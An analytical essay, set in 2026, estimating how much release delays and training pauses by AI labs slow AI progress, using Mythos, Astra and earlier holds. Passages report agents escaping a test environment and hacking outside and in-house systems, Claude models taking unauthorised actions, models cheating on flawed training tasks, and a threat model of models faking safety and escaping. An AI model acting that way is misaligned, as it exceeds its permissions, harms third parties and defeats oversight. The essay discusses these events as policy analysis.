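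OpenAI had already kept GPT-3 secret for some time. Cottier guessed, with low confidence, that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner and that DeepMind could have published its model Gopher nine months sooner. A senior member of OpenAI later played down the GPT-3 delay ("it's months, it doesn't really count") and described the strain of waiting when another group might publish first.

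If Cottier's estimate for Google and DeepMind is right, those months may have slowed progress more than the later product delays did. Rivals can start copying a method once they know it works, even if they can't use the model, but if they have never heard of the model, they must first make the discovery themselves or hear a rumour.

### Rivals who fill the gap

A release delay stops slowing the field once someone else offers what the lab is withholding. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of Cottier's study, reports that the first model better than GPT-3, Gopher, came seven months after GPT-3's publication, and the first equally good open model came 23 months after it.

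Competitors can now match an existing model much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a three-month delay is long enough for it to fall by between a half and almost two thirds. An older estimate, for pre-training alone from 2012 to 2023, is that it fell by a factor of three each year, or about a quarter every three months.

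The leading companies' models are also close in capability. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on its capabilities index and led on mathematics, but not on software engineering. If OpenAI had withheld that model, programmers would still have had an equal or better one from a competitor.

However, rivals sometimes fill a gap only because the leader has shown them what to build. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of o1, OpenAI's 2024 model that introduced long written reasoning. Many researchers had experimented with the idea before, but others invested heavily only after OpenAI's striking demonstration. Delaying the first model of a new kind should therefore slow progress more than delaying a later one.

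### The replacement argument

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a unilateral commitment to pause training or delay release if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argues in the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

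Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity, and that it might help them raise money and recruit staff. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to stop if the others did too. He thinks a unilateral pause could become a good idea in the future, for instance as an alarm signal, but that a company should not promise one in advance.

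Many people at the labs accept at least part of this. The employees who asked the US government for help with a slowdown said that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. There is some historical support for their claim. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training in 2023, no lab stopped, and a Lawfare article says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

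Critics answer that the argument leaves out how a pause would change other companies' behaviour. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, imagines that Anthropic stops improving its models for three months, puts everything into safety and lets outsiders verify this. According to the post, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face enormous pressure to follow, since the heads of both have said they would stop if others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs might carry on, but the post argues that they could not catch up much in three months. In the discussion, one participant doubted that xAI was close at all, because it was selling much of its computing power to Anthropic. Another said that a unilateral pause can only work once and is very unlikely to spread.

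The post also notes that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office responded by calling for a German AI safety institute, which the post's writer had not thought likely before. Mythos's hacking ability alone might have prompted this, but a company makes its warning more believable when it gives up revenue.

Others worry about the effect of making this argument publicly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic should admit it won't keep its old promises. But he expects the admission will leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and fears that worse competitors will become an excuse for almost any risk. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also prefers honesty to empty commitments, but warns that other companies may use the change to justify weakening their own.

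The replacement argument, as a claim about speed, is strongest when labs don't share their work. Advanced AI then arrives when the fastest lab builds it, so a pause by that lab can delay it by no more than the lab's lead over the next one. Anthropic's new policy fits this reasoning. The company still promises to delay development and deployment if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

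The argument is weaker when labs learn from one another, because rivals who continue at their usual pace do not make up for the ideas the pausing lab would have contributed. They would have to speed up to replace those ideas fully. They might do so with the investors, staff and customers the pausing lab loses, but three months is a short time to hire people and put new chips to work.

Anthropic and its critics mostly argue about development pauses. A release delay sets the lab back much less than a pause and gives rivals less to gain. It also withholds less from the field, so rivals have less to replace.

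### Progress that catches up

Even if no rival fills the gap, faster progress later may make up for some of the delay. Christiano made this argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, against people who wanted to slow AI by not making models more useful. If models stay awkward to use, people underestimate them for longer. Once people notice what the models can do, investment rises faster, and from a lower starting point. He would prefer transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a cheaper training run leaves more room for a sudden jump in spending. He expected such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of the slowdown.

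"Most of the benefits" may not mean most of the months, because Christiano thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers have models close to the dangerous ones. He therefore considers a slow start followed by a fast finish a poor trade, even if the finish comes somewhat later. His argument supports the view that catch-up cancels a large share of the delay, but it gives no figure.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what could happen after a pause. Progress may resume at its old rate, so that labs never make up the lost time, or labs may catch up to the curve they would have followed without the pause. The article places the truth "somewhere in the middle" but gives no more precise estimate.

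*Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives the strongest reason to expect little catch-up after a pause. Progress needs chips, research, engineering tools and skilled people, and a pause on large training runs lowers demand for nearly all of them. Companies build fewer chip factories, investors fund less research, and fewer students enter the field. Less unused potential therefore builds up than if the pause held back only one input while the rest kept improving. Many of the steps in AI progress also have to happen in order, so they may take almost as long after the pause as before it.

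Few technologies are known to have caught up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by fast growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the war. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but car builders could not easily get them until the late 1950s. Jet cars broke the record repeatedly for two years from 1963, though the record did not quite return to its earlier trend.

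A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog suggested that AI may be different because it may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause, whereas most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which would stop. AI Impacts had already answered part of this argument. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of the relevant chips, so a pause in AI would also slow progress in chips, while record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

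The objection to catch-up is weaker for a release delay of a few months. A chip maker won't cancel a factory, and a student won't change career, because one lab launches a model in June instead of March. Nearly all the inputs keep growing during the delay and are available as soon as the model launches. But some steps still take a fixed time. If the launch would have persuaded a company to build a data centre that takes two years, launching three months late probably makes the data centre three months late too. For short delays, a reasonable guess is that catch-up recovers about half of the lost progress, though anything from none to nearly all is possible.

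### Turning nominal delay into net delay

These considerations fit into one formula:

net delay = nominal delay × share of progress that depends on release × (1 − share filled by rivals) × (1 − share later caught up)

The pass-through is the product of the last three terms. In the first worked example, the release made half the field 10% faster, so 5% of progress depended on it. A rival's similar model filled two thirds of the gap, leaving one third. With no catch-up, the pass-through is 5% × 1/3, or 1.7%.

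Because the terms are multiplied, one small term makes the net delay small. Even if a model would contribute a great deal to progress, withholding it would slow progress very little if an equal one were about to be released.

The formula cannot produce a negative result, so we have to subtract separately any speed-up that the delay causes. Rumours of a withheld model can make a rival hurry, for example, as rumours about Claude reportedly hurried the release of ChatGPT. The formula's terms also depend on one another, because a crowded field contains more companies that can fill the gap but also more that could have learned from the release.

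### What the ChatGPT guesses imply

Nobody has measured any of the three terms directly, but Christiano's and Habryka's guesses about ChatGPT give a rough check on their product. Set against the 15 weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4, those guesses imply a pass-through of 7–27% for Christiano and 53–107% for Habryka. Neither man made this comparison himself, and it depends on several assumptions:

- GPT-4 would have come out on the same day and caused the same awakening.
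- No other company would have caused it sooner.
- Both guesses already allow for whatever rivals would have filled in and whatever progress would have caught up.

The same guesses would imply a higher pass-through if another company had launched an equally exciting chatbot in January 2023, because ChatGPT's absence would then have delayed the awakening by much less than 15 weeks. They would imply a lower pass-through if GPT-4 had been less exciting without ChatGPT to prepare the public, because the delay would then have been longer.

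Habryka's figures can exceed 100% because they include his small chance of a much worse race. Without that chance, they are about 3 to 10 weeks, or 20–67%. The middle of that range is a little under 40%, compared with about 13% for Christiano's. For a delay to the public awakening, 25% is a fair compromise between the two.

The public and investors have known what language models can do since 2023, so most delays since then have mainly kept rivals from getting a tool, some ideas to copy and a target to beat. Cottier's findings suggest that copying saves anywhere from a few percent of a project to perhaps a sixth, so 5–15% is a plausible range for the share of progress that depends on one release. The other figures in the table are also judgements, and the last row shows just one of the combinations that give a quarter.

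| Type of hold | Depends on release | Filled by rivals | Caught up later | Pass-through | Net delay per month of hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, low estimate | 5% | 80% | 50% | 0.5% | About 4 hours |
| Ordinary model, high estimate | 15% | 50% | 0% | 7.5% | About 2 days |
| Model that would start the public awakening | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% | About 1 week |

In the last row, rivals fill none of the gap because the nominal delay ends when someone else starts the awakening. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 belongs in that row, but only one to two months of it count, because that is probably how long it delayed the rush into AI. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are closer to the ordinary models, for which a month of waiting slows AI progress by about two days even on the high estimate.

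## Does a delay count if the lab keeps training and using the model?

By the estimates above, withholding an ordinary model slows AI by at most about two days a month, partly because the lab can keep using the model to build the next one. This made little difference when language models could barely help with research, but by 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. That year, leading labs delayed the release of finished models and paused some training of new ones, and the two had different effects.

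### Mythos inside and outside Anthropic

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's own systems, a check it had never done before an internal launch. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release mainly because of its hacking ability, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). The model could independently find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. In outside tests, it was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws first. This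 restriction was voluntary, since Anthropic's safety policy did not require it.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July.

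The public therefore waited 15 weeks longer than Anthropic's staff for a model of this class. Not all of that was a safety delay. Acharya and Delaney note in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies normally use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, so Anthropic would probably have spent the six weeks before the announcement on testing anyway. The suspension in June was the government's decision. That leaves the nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June as the safety delay, assuming that Anthropic could otherwise have launched on the day of the announcement.

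At the rates estimated for an ordinary model, the nine-week delay slowed AI progress by between eight hours and five days. Rivals could not use Mythos for their own research during that time, but Anthropic could. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), also dated 7 April, says that staff used the model widely for research, security and training other models, often as an autonomous agent.

By August Anthropic had an even stronger model, which it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly either. If a lab never releases a model, the nominal delay can be indefinite while the lab's own work continues as before.

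### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused some of its training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, it shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with much tighter limits. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and learns from the attempts that succeed.

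OpenAI had a separate concern about Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also told the US government it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

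| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a training service, then restored it with restrictions |
| Soon afterwards | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
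| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with added safeguards |

OpenAI announced its two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the pause had ended. OpenAI said it had needed the time to secure and test its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued while the largest run was on hold.

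The company was mainly trying to make its own work safe, and slowing AI was a side effect. Helen Toner approved of this approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she sees pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Such a pause ends when the engineers finish, so it slows AI less if they work well.

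The delay to Astra's release was at most the 27 days from 7 August to 3 September. It was probably shorter, because OpenAI was still evaluating the model on 7 August and had not announced a release date. On 1 September, OpenAI said only that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" over the previous several weeks (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for more than two weeks while it set higher standards for the safety and security of the systems that would run them. It restarted the largest of them on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

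### Anthropic's less visible slowdowns

In mid-August Anthropic was still arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, after two sets of incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, it had stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of training tasks) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by then.

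Anthropic had also slowed its development in the spring, while the public was waiting for Mythos. For about a month from April, it allowed no changes to the environments it used to train its main models. Models had been learning to cheat on flawed tasks, and the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

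It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily moved some researchers from pre-training or reinforcement learning to safeguards. These measures got much less attention than the Mythos hold, but they took people away from building models, which a release delay doesn't necessarily do. Some of the work may have sped up later training, though, because a model learns less from broken tasks.

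### What a held model contributes to the next one

Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. That doesn't mean Anthropic's models improved eight times as fast, because researchers also have to decide what to try and need computing power to test their ideas at scale.

In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this gain less than doubled its overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If each 1% increase in productivity speeds up progress by a fixed percentage, these figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.3 times as fast.

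Only part of that is due to Mythos, because staff would otherwise have used an older model. If Mythos made research 10% faster than its predecessor did, Anthropic gained about six days of work in the nine weeks from the announcement to Fable 5's release. It would have gained those days even if it had released Mythos at once, so the hold did not speed up Anthropic's research. But if Anthropic had also kept the model from its staff, it would have lost those six days. If Anthropic accounts for a quarter of all progress in the field (another invented figure), this would have delayed the field as a whole by about a day and a half.

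A release delay may even help a lab's own research slightly. Serving a popular model takes a lot of computing power, and until the launch the lab can use some of that power for experiments.

These estimates could be too low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised a similar argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. In April, Anthropic also could not yet observe how much Mythos helped with later models. By August, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

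OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI had measured running time, not output. It added up the hours agents ran and divided by eight, the length of a standard workday. A single agent that ran for 24 hours would count as three workdays, even if a person could have finished the same task in a few hours.

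The other figures in the report have similar limits. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which allows more experiments with or without agents. Researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they delegated very little high-level planning. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these numbers.

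### Why this mattered less in 2019 and 2022

GPT-2 and the 2022 version of Claude could do little research, so letting staff use them internally did not undermine the delays. The models could speed up AI progress mainly through other people seeing them, copying them or investing because of them.

When a lab's best model can do research, withholding it sets rivals back more, because they could have used it to work faster. The 10% speed-up assumed in the first worked example could be about right for Mythos, if rivals had nothing similar. But the lab also benefits much more from using such a model itself, and delaying the release doesn't reduce that benefit.

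### Could delaying only the public release do harm?

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such delays may be harmful, which goes further than saying they achieve little. The post was written for a blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI could escape human control.

The argument starts with a lab using a new model internally to help build a stronger one, which it only later offers to the public. If the first model has harmful goals and does most of the research, it can pass those goals on to its successor. The most important mistake may therefore happen before the lab tests the successor for public release. A very capable successor could also pass the tests by pretending to be safe, escape from the lab, or persuade people to release it.

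A delay keeps people outside the lab from seeing what AI can do. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI begin to improve itself rapidly, which is partly why nobody responds effectively. A delay also prevents outside researchers from using the best model to study safety, and it gives a small group sole use of a powerful tool.

The gap between internal and public models can widen even if delays don't get longer. If a lab starts progressing twice as fast, a nine-week delay leaves the public as far behind as an 18-week delay did before.

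The post accepts three main objections to its argument:

- Releasing a model can help people misuse it, for instance to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. The post concedes that delay probably reduces this danger for a few weeks or months. Over one to five years it finds the effect less clear, because defenders also learn from using the model, and a later release could bring a large and sudden jump in what everyone can do.
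- Rivals can use a released model to speed up their own research, which shortens timelines and reduces the leader's advantage. The post suggests that labs could block such use of their public models, as Anthropic has begun to try to do.
- Delaying a release could be a first step towards delaying internal use or development. The post considers this quite possible, but asks people who support delays for this reason to say so openly.

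Events in 2026 only weakly support the last of these. Labs paused some training a few months after the Mythos hold, but OpenAI and Anthropic presented the pauses as a response to what their models had done or might be able to do, not as an extension of earlier release delays. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry instead credited the July letter in which lab employees asked for help with a slowdown.

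During the Mythos hold, the public knew more about the model than outsiders know about the fictional company's models in *AI 2027*. Anthropic published a detailed account of Mythos, which most people could not use, and officials in Germany reacted within weeks. The post replies that reports and limited access miss most of the benefit, because people understand a model much better once they can all use it. Secrecy would be considerably worse than what Anthropic did, and a model such as Model 2, which the company never intends to release, is closer to that case.

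The post argues against these delays mostly on safety grounds, and it accepts that releasing a model brings advanced AI closer. Someone could therefore agree that the Mythos hold made the world less safe and still count it as a few days of deceleration.

### The case for holding Mythos

Even so, there was a good case for not giving Mythos to everyone in April. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasted it with GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld out of general caution without knowing what the model might do. He saw a specific danger in Mythos, expecting that if anyone with a credit card could use it, attackers would find unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software and cause chaos.

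Tests on the Firefox browser support the claim that Mythos was better at exploiting software flaws than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did far better on a standardised version of the task, though Anthropic had removed some of the browser's usual defences. A few weeks' head start is valuable if defenders use it to fix such flaws.

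*Beware delaying public deployment* disagrees about Mythos in particular. It rates the risk of global catastrophe from models at that level as quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a wave of break-ins would do a lot of damage without being a global catastrophe.

Keeping a model private does not remove every danger either. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, points out that criminals or foreign governments could steal a model from the lab, or an employee could misuse it. Tests before public release do little to reduce these risks, which begin as soon as the model exists.

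The case for holding back Mythos depends on software security, and would be just as strong if doing so had no effect on when advanced AI arrives.

### How much time the OpenAI pause cost

OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no estimate of the time lost. It did publish some figures on what happened to its computing power, which put rough limits on that time.

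In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted most of it to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

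The restrictions may have slowed OpenAI's progress that week by more than 2%. An experiment on an older model is probably less useful for building the next one than an experiment on Astra, or researchers would have chosen it in the first place. The figures also cover only one week, after the two-week pause had ended. During the pause, total computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply, and most of the Astra runs between 20 July and 6 August tested the new safety and security measures.

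If the two-week pause stopped between a quarter and all of OpenAI's progress, the company lost between three and a half days and two weeks. If OpenAI accounts for a quarter of the field's progress, and its rivals' pace didn't change, the field as a whole lost between one and three and a half days. If OpenAI later made up half of that loss, the low estimate drops to about half a day. Delaying Astra's release by 27 days would have slowed the field by between three hours and two days, so the pause probably had a larger effect even though it was about half as long.

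The delay to OpenAI's largest planned run could add to this. OpenAI has not given the original start date, but if it was 20 July, the run began more than five weeks late. But the chips reserved for the run may have been used for other useful work in the meantime.

Part of the pause would have happened anyway, because a company whose software has broken into other firms and into its own research systems has to shut something down and repair it, whatever it believes about advanced AI. OpenAI also spent additional weeks gathering evidence that its models were aligned before it started the largest run. Those weeks are easier to attribute to concern about safety.

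### Which holds count now

The estimates in this table use the same assumptions, with each leading lab responsible for a quarter of all progress.

| What the lab does | Example from 2026 | What it slows | Slowdown per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays public release but keeps using the model | Mythos, April to June | Rivals' research, some revenue | 4 hours to 2 days |
| Keeps a model private for good | Anthropic's Model 2 | The same, until rivals have an equal | 4 hours to 2 days at first |
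| Pauses training of its newest models | OpenAI after the July break-in | Its own next models | 1 to 7 days |
| Restricts internal use | OpenAI's limits on Astra from 7 August | Research that needs that model | Depends on the alternatives |

A release delay can still slow AI progress slightly if the withheld model is clearly better than anything rivals have and would help them do research. Otherwise, a delay now has almost no effect. A training pause slows progress more, but only to the extent that the lab does not move its chips and people to other work that brings advanced AI closer.

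These pauses are still short. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also saw a strong argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need them for defence.

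Restricting internal use is the most direct way to stop a model from speeding up the development of its successor, but labs have done little of it. Anthropic delayed staff access to Mythos by 24 hours for a safety check, and the public got access 15 weeks after the staff did.

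## Are all months of delay worth the same?

People want advanced AI to arrive later so that they can prepare, and how much they can prepare in a month depends on which models exist and how many people are working on the problem. Subtracting the months gained by delays from the months lost to acceleration ignores this difference by counting every month as equally valuable, so it works only if the question is just when advanced AI arrives.

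Suppose OpenAI's early work on scaling led the field to reach GPT-3, and everything after it, two months sooner. Researchers then had two fewer months in which GPT-2 was the best language model, but just as much time with each later model. A one-month pause in 2026 gives them an extra month with models that can break into other companies' computers. Someone who studies how models deceive people would gladly trade the two months with GPT-2 for the one in 2026. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law can use any month equally well, so the same trade would leave it one month worse off.

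### What extra time was worth in 2019

Christiano's case for discounting early months has two parts. First, he wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that bringing the public awakening forward by a week did no major harm, because so little work to reduce AI risk was going on in any given week of 2018. Second, his argument about catch-up rests on the belief that most useful safety work needs models close to the dangerous ones, because only those show the faults researchers most need to study, such as behaving well in training so that they can pursue other goals later.

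Christiano's own research is an example. He hoped to go beyond RLHF with methods in which models help people judge difficult answers, for instance by debating each other. He expected these methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but says they needed models roughly 100 times larger, so two more months in 2019 would have done little for that research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further, arguing that slowing down made little sense even in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

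But the alignment researchers Alexander spoke to in early 2023 were already busy with existing models and would have liked to understand those before the next generation came out. One said the arguments for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

These accounts agree that a month around 2018 was worth little to people who experiment on models. The researchers are probably more reliable about 2023 than Amodei, because his company was training larger models that year and he would prefer to believe that slowing down was pointless. If he is right that extra time had no good use in 2023, the month or two gained by holding back Claude in 2022 was not worth much either, unless a calmer start to the race made it easier for labs to cooperate later.

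### Preparation that takes years

People who count early months at full value say that harmless chatbots "burn timeline". Alexander explains this with an imaginary environmental group whose research and proposed laws would have solar power ready by 2045. An oil company then invents a fuel that will put every major city underwater by 2031. The fuel does no harm in its first years, but the group needed those years for its plan.

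Some preparation for AI takes time but doesn't require powerful models. A student who began a doctorate in 2019, for example, could be supervising others by the mid-2020s. Officials have to learn a subject before they can write sensible rules about it, and new institutions need time to hire people and earn trust. If the number of safety researchers grew by 25% a year (an invented figure) regardless of AI progress, delaying every later model by two months would leave the field about 4% larger when each one appeared.

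But if people join the field because they have seen what AI can do, slower progress delays their arrival too, and the two months of delay achieve nothing. The case for early months is therefore strongest for preparation already under way in 2019, and by Christiano's account there was not much of it.

### When to pause

Several writers in 2026 have asked when a slowdown would do the most good. Bostrom compares the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready with the period from then until its full deployment. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress in the first period, because nobody has the AGI system yet, and very rapid progress for some weeks or months once researchers have it. He calls this second phase a "safety windfall". He assumes progress then stays fast for about another year before slowing.

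Under these assumptions, a small change in the length of the final pause matters more than an equal change in when AGI becomes available. In some scenarios, it is even better to reach AGI sooner so that the productive period starts earlier. But Bostrom reaches this result partly by assuming that late research is more productive, and he considers only the interests of people alive today, some of whom will die during any long wait.

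*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that an early pause can reduce risk more than a late one. Gan models the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the main scenario, a lab can pause development for 12 months and use the freed computing power for safety research. If this research is equally productive whenever it is done and its results stay useful, the best time to pause is at the beginning, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Early discoveries make every later model safer, whereas a lab that pauses late is already running a dangerous model during the pause.

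Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end. In that case, the best time to begin is about nine months in. Even then, waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 without waiting. These numbers all depend on one group's judgements about risk, and Gan describes them as a scenario, not estimates.

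Gan's 18 months begin with AI far more capable than GPT-2, so the results don't apply directly to 2019. But both conditions for waiting hold more strongly over the longer period starting in 2019. Safety research was much less productive then, and much of what people learned from GPT-2 does not apply to agents that write software. These are good reasons to give delays in 2019 a low weight, but they don't show that the last month before advanced AI is the most valuable.

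The AI Futures Project, whose judgements Gan uses, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks a wiser civilisation would hold back a good deal, especially as it approached AI powerful enough to transform the world. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, adds that time still matters even if AI does most of the alignment research. Both pieces discuss what to do from 2026 onwards, so neither implies that a month of delay in 2019 was worth as much.

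### What the labs did with the wait

A month of delay is worth more if people use it well. At the start of Gan's 18 months, a one-month pause removes about 18% of the total danger if the freed computing power goes to safety research, about 8% if safety research keeps its usual share, and about 4% if all the computing power goes to serving customers.

A release delay does not by itself free up computing power for research, so its value depends on what else the lab and its partners did during that time. The last column of the table is a judgement.

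| Model | Documented use of the wait | Could the work have followed release? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Studies of misuse, bias and detection | Mostly, though perhaps after the first misuse |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Outside testing, training on refusals, product work | The testing partly; the refusals had to come first to protect the public |
| Claude, 2022 | Safety research at Anthropic | Mostly, with some staff busy serving customers |
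| Mythos, 2026 | Partners' repairs to important software | No, because attackers would have had the model too |

If OpenAI had released GPT-2, more than four groups could have studied it. Anthropic could have kept experimenting with Claude after putting it on sale, as it has with every version since. For this kind of research, waiting adds only as much time as the net delay, which for GPT-2 was a few days at most.

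The Mythos repairs had to come before release, but they protect software against attackers and do little to prepare anyone for more advanced AI. The same is largely true of GPT-4's refusals. So the months of delay were most useful for a purpose that has little to do with timelines, and it would be a mistake to count all of them as time gained for alignment research.

### A later warning

A delay can also postpone the response to AI. Karnofsky suspected that a later launch of ChatGPT would have delayed regulation more than research, because lawmakers may react to public excitement and then need a fixed amount of time to regulate, however good the models are.

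The estimates for Claude show how this could happen. Holding it back delayed the public awakening by perhaps six weeks. If that delayed advanced AI by a quarter as much, advanced AI will arrive about ten days later. In that case, lawmakers who began to act only after the awakening have about a month less before it arrives, while researchers who were already at work in 2022 gain ten days. By the same reasoning, anything that sped up ChatGPT's release gave lawmakers more time, though the extra time helps only if they use it.

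Some people conclude that the early releases were good. One commenter on the 2025 critique of Anthropic's founders accepted that GPT-3 had accelerated AI with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought that the sooner GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, the better. If nobody had scaled up language models until later, faster chips would have made progress quicker once it began. An early start gives people more time to work with weak systems and understand them before powerful ones arrive.

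The critic replied that the race after ChatGPT had also drawn more money into making chips. The commenter agreed, but maintained that an earlier start still makes the last stage slower. Neither gave figures. The commenter suggested that people in AI safety disagree about this because those who think alignment is mainly a theoretical problem want as many years as possible, while those who think it requires experiments on real systems care more about how quickly the last stage goes.

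*How to think about slowing AI* describes the corresponding danger for delays. If progress partly catches up after a temporary slowdown, powerful AI arrives later but the crucial period just before it is shorter. Suppose an early slowdown sets the field back two months, and the field recovers one of them by moving faster through the final stage. Powerful AI then arrives a month later, but the final stage is a month shorter, which is a loss for anyone who values only time in that stage.

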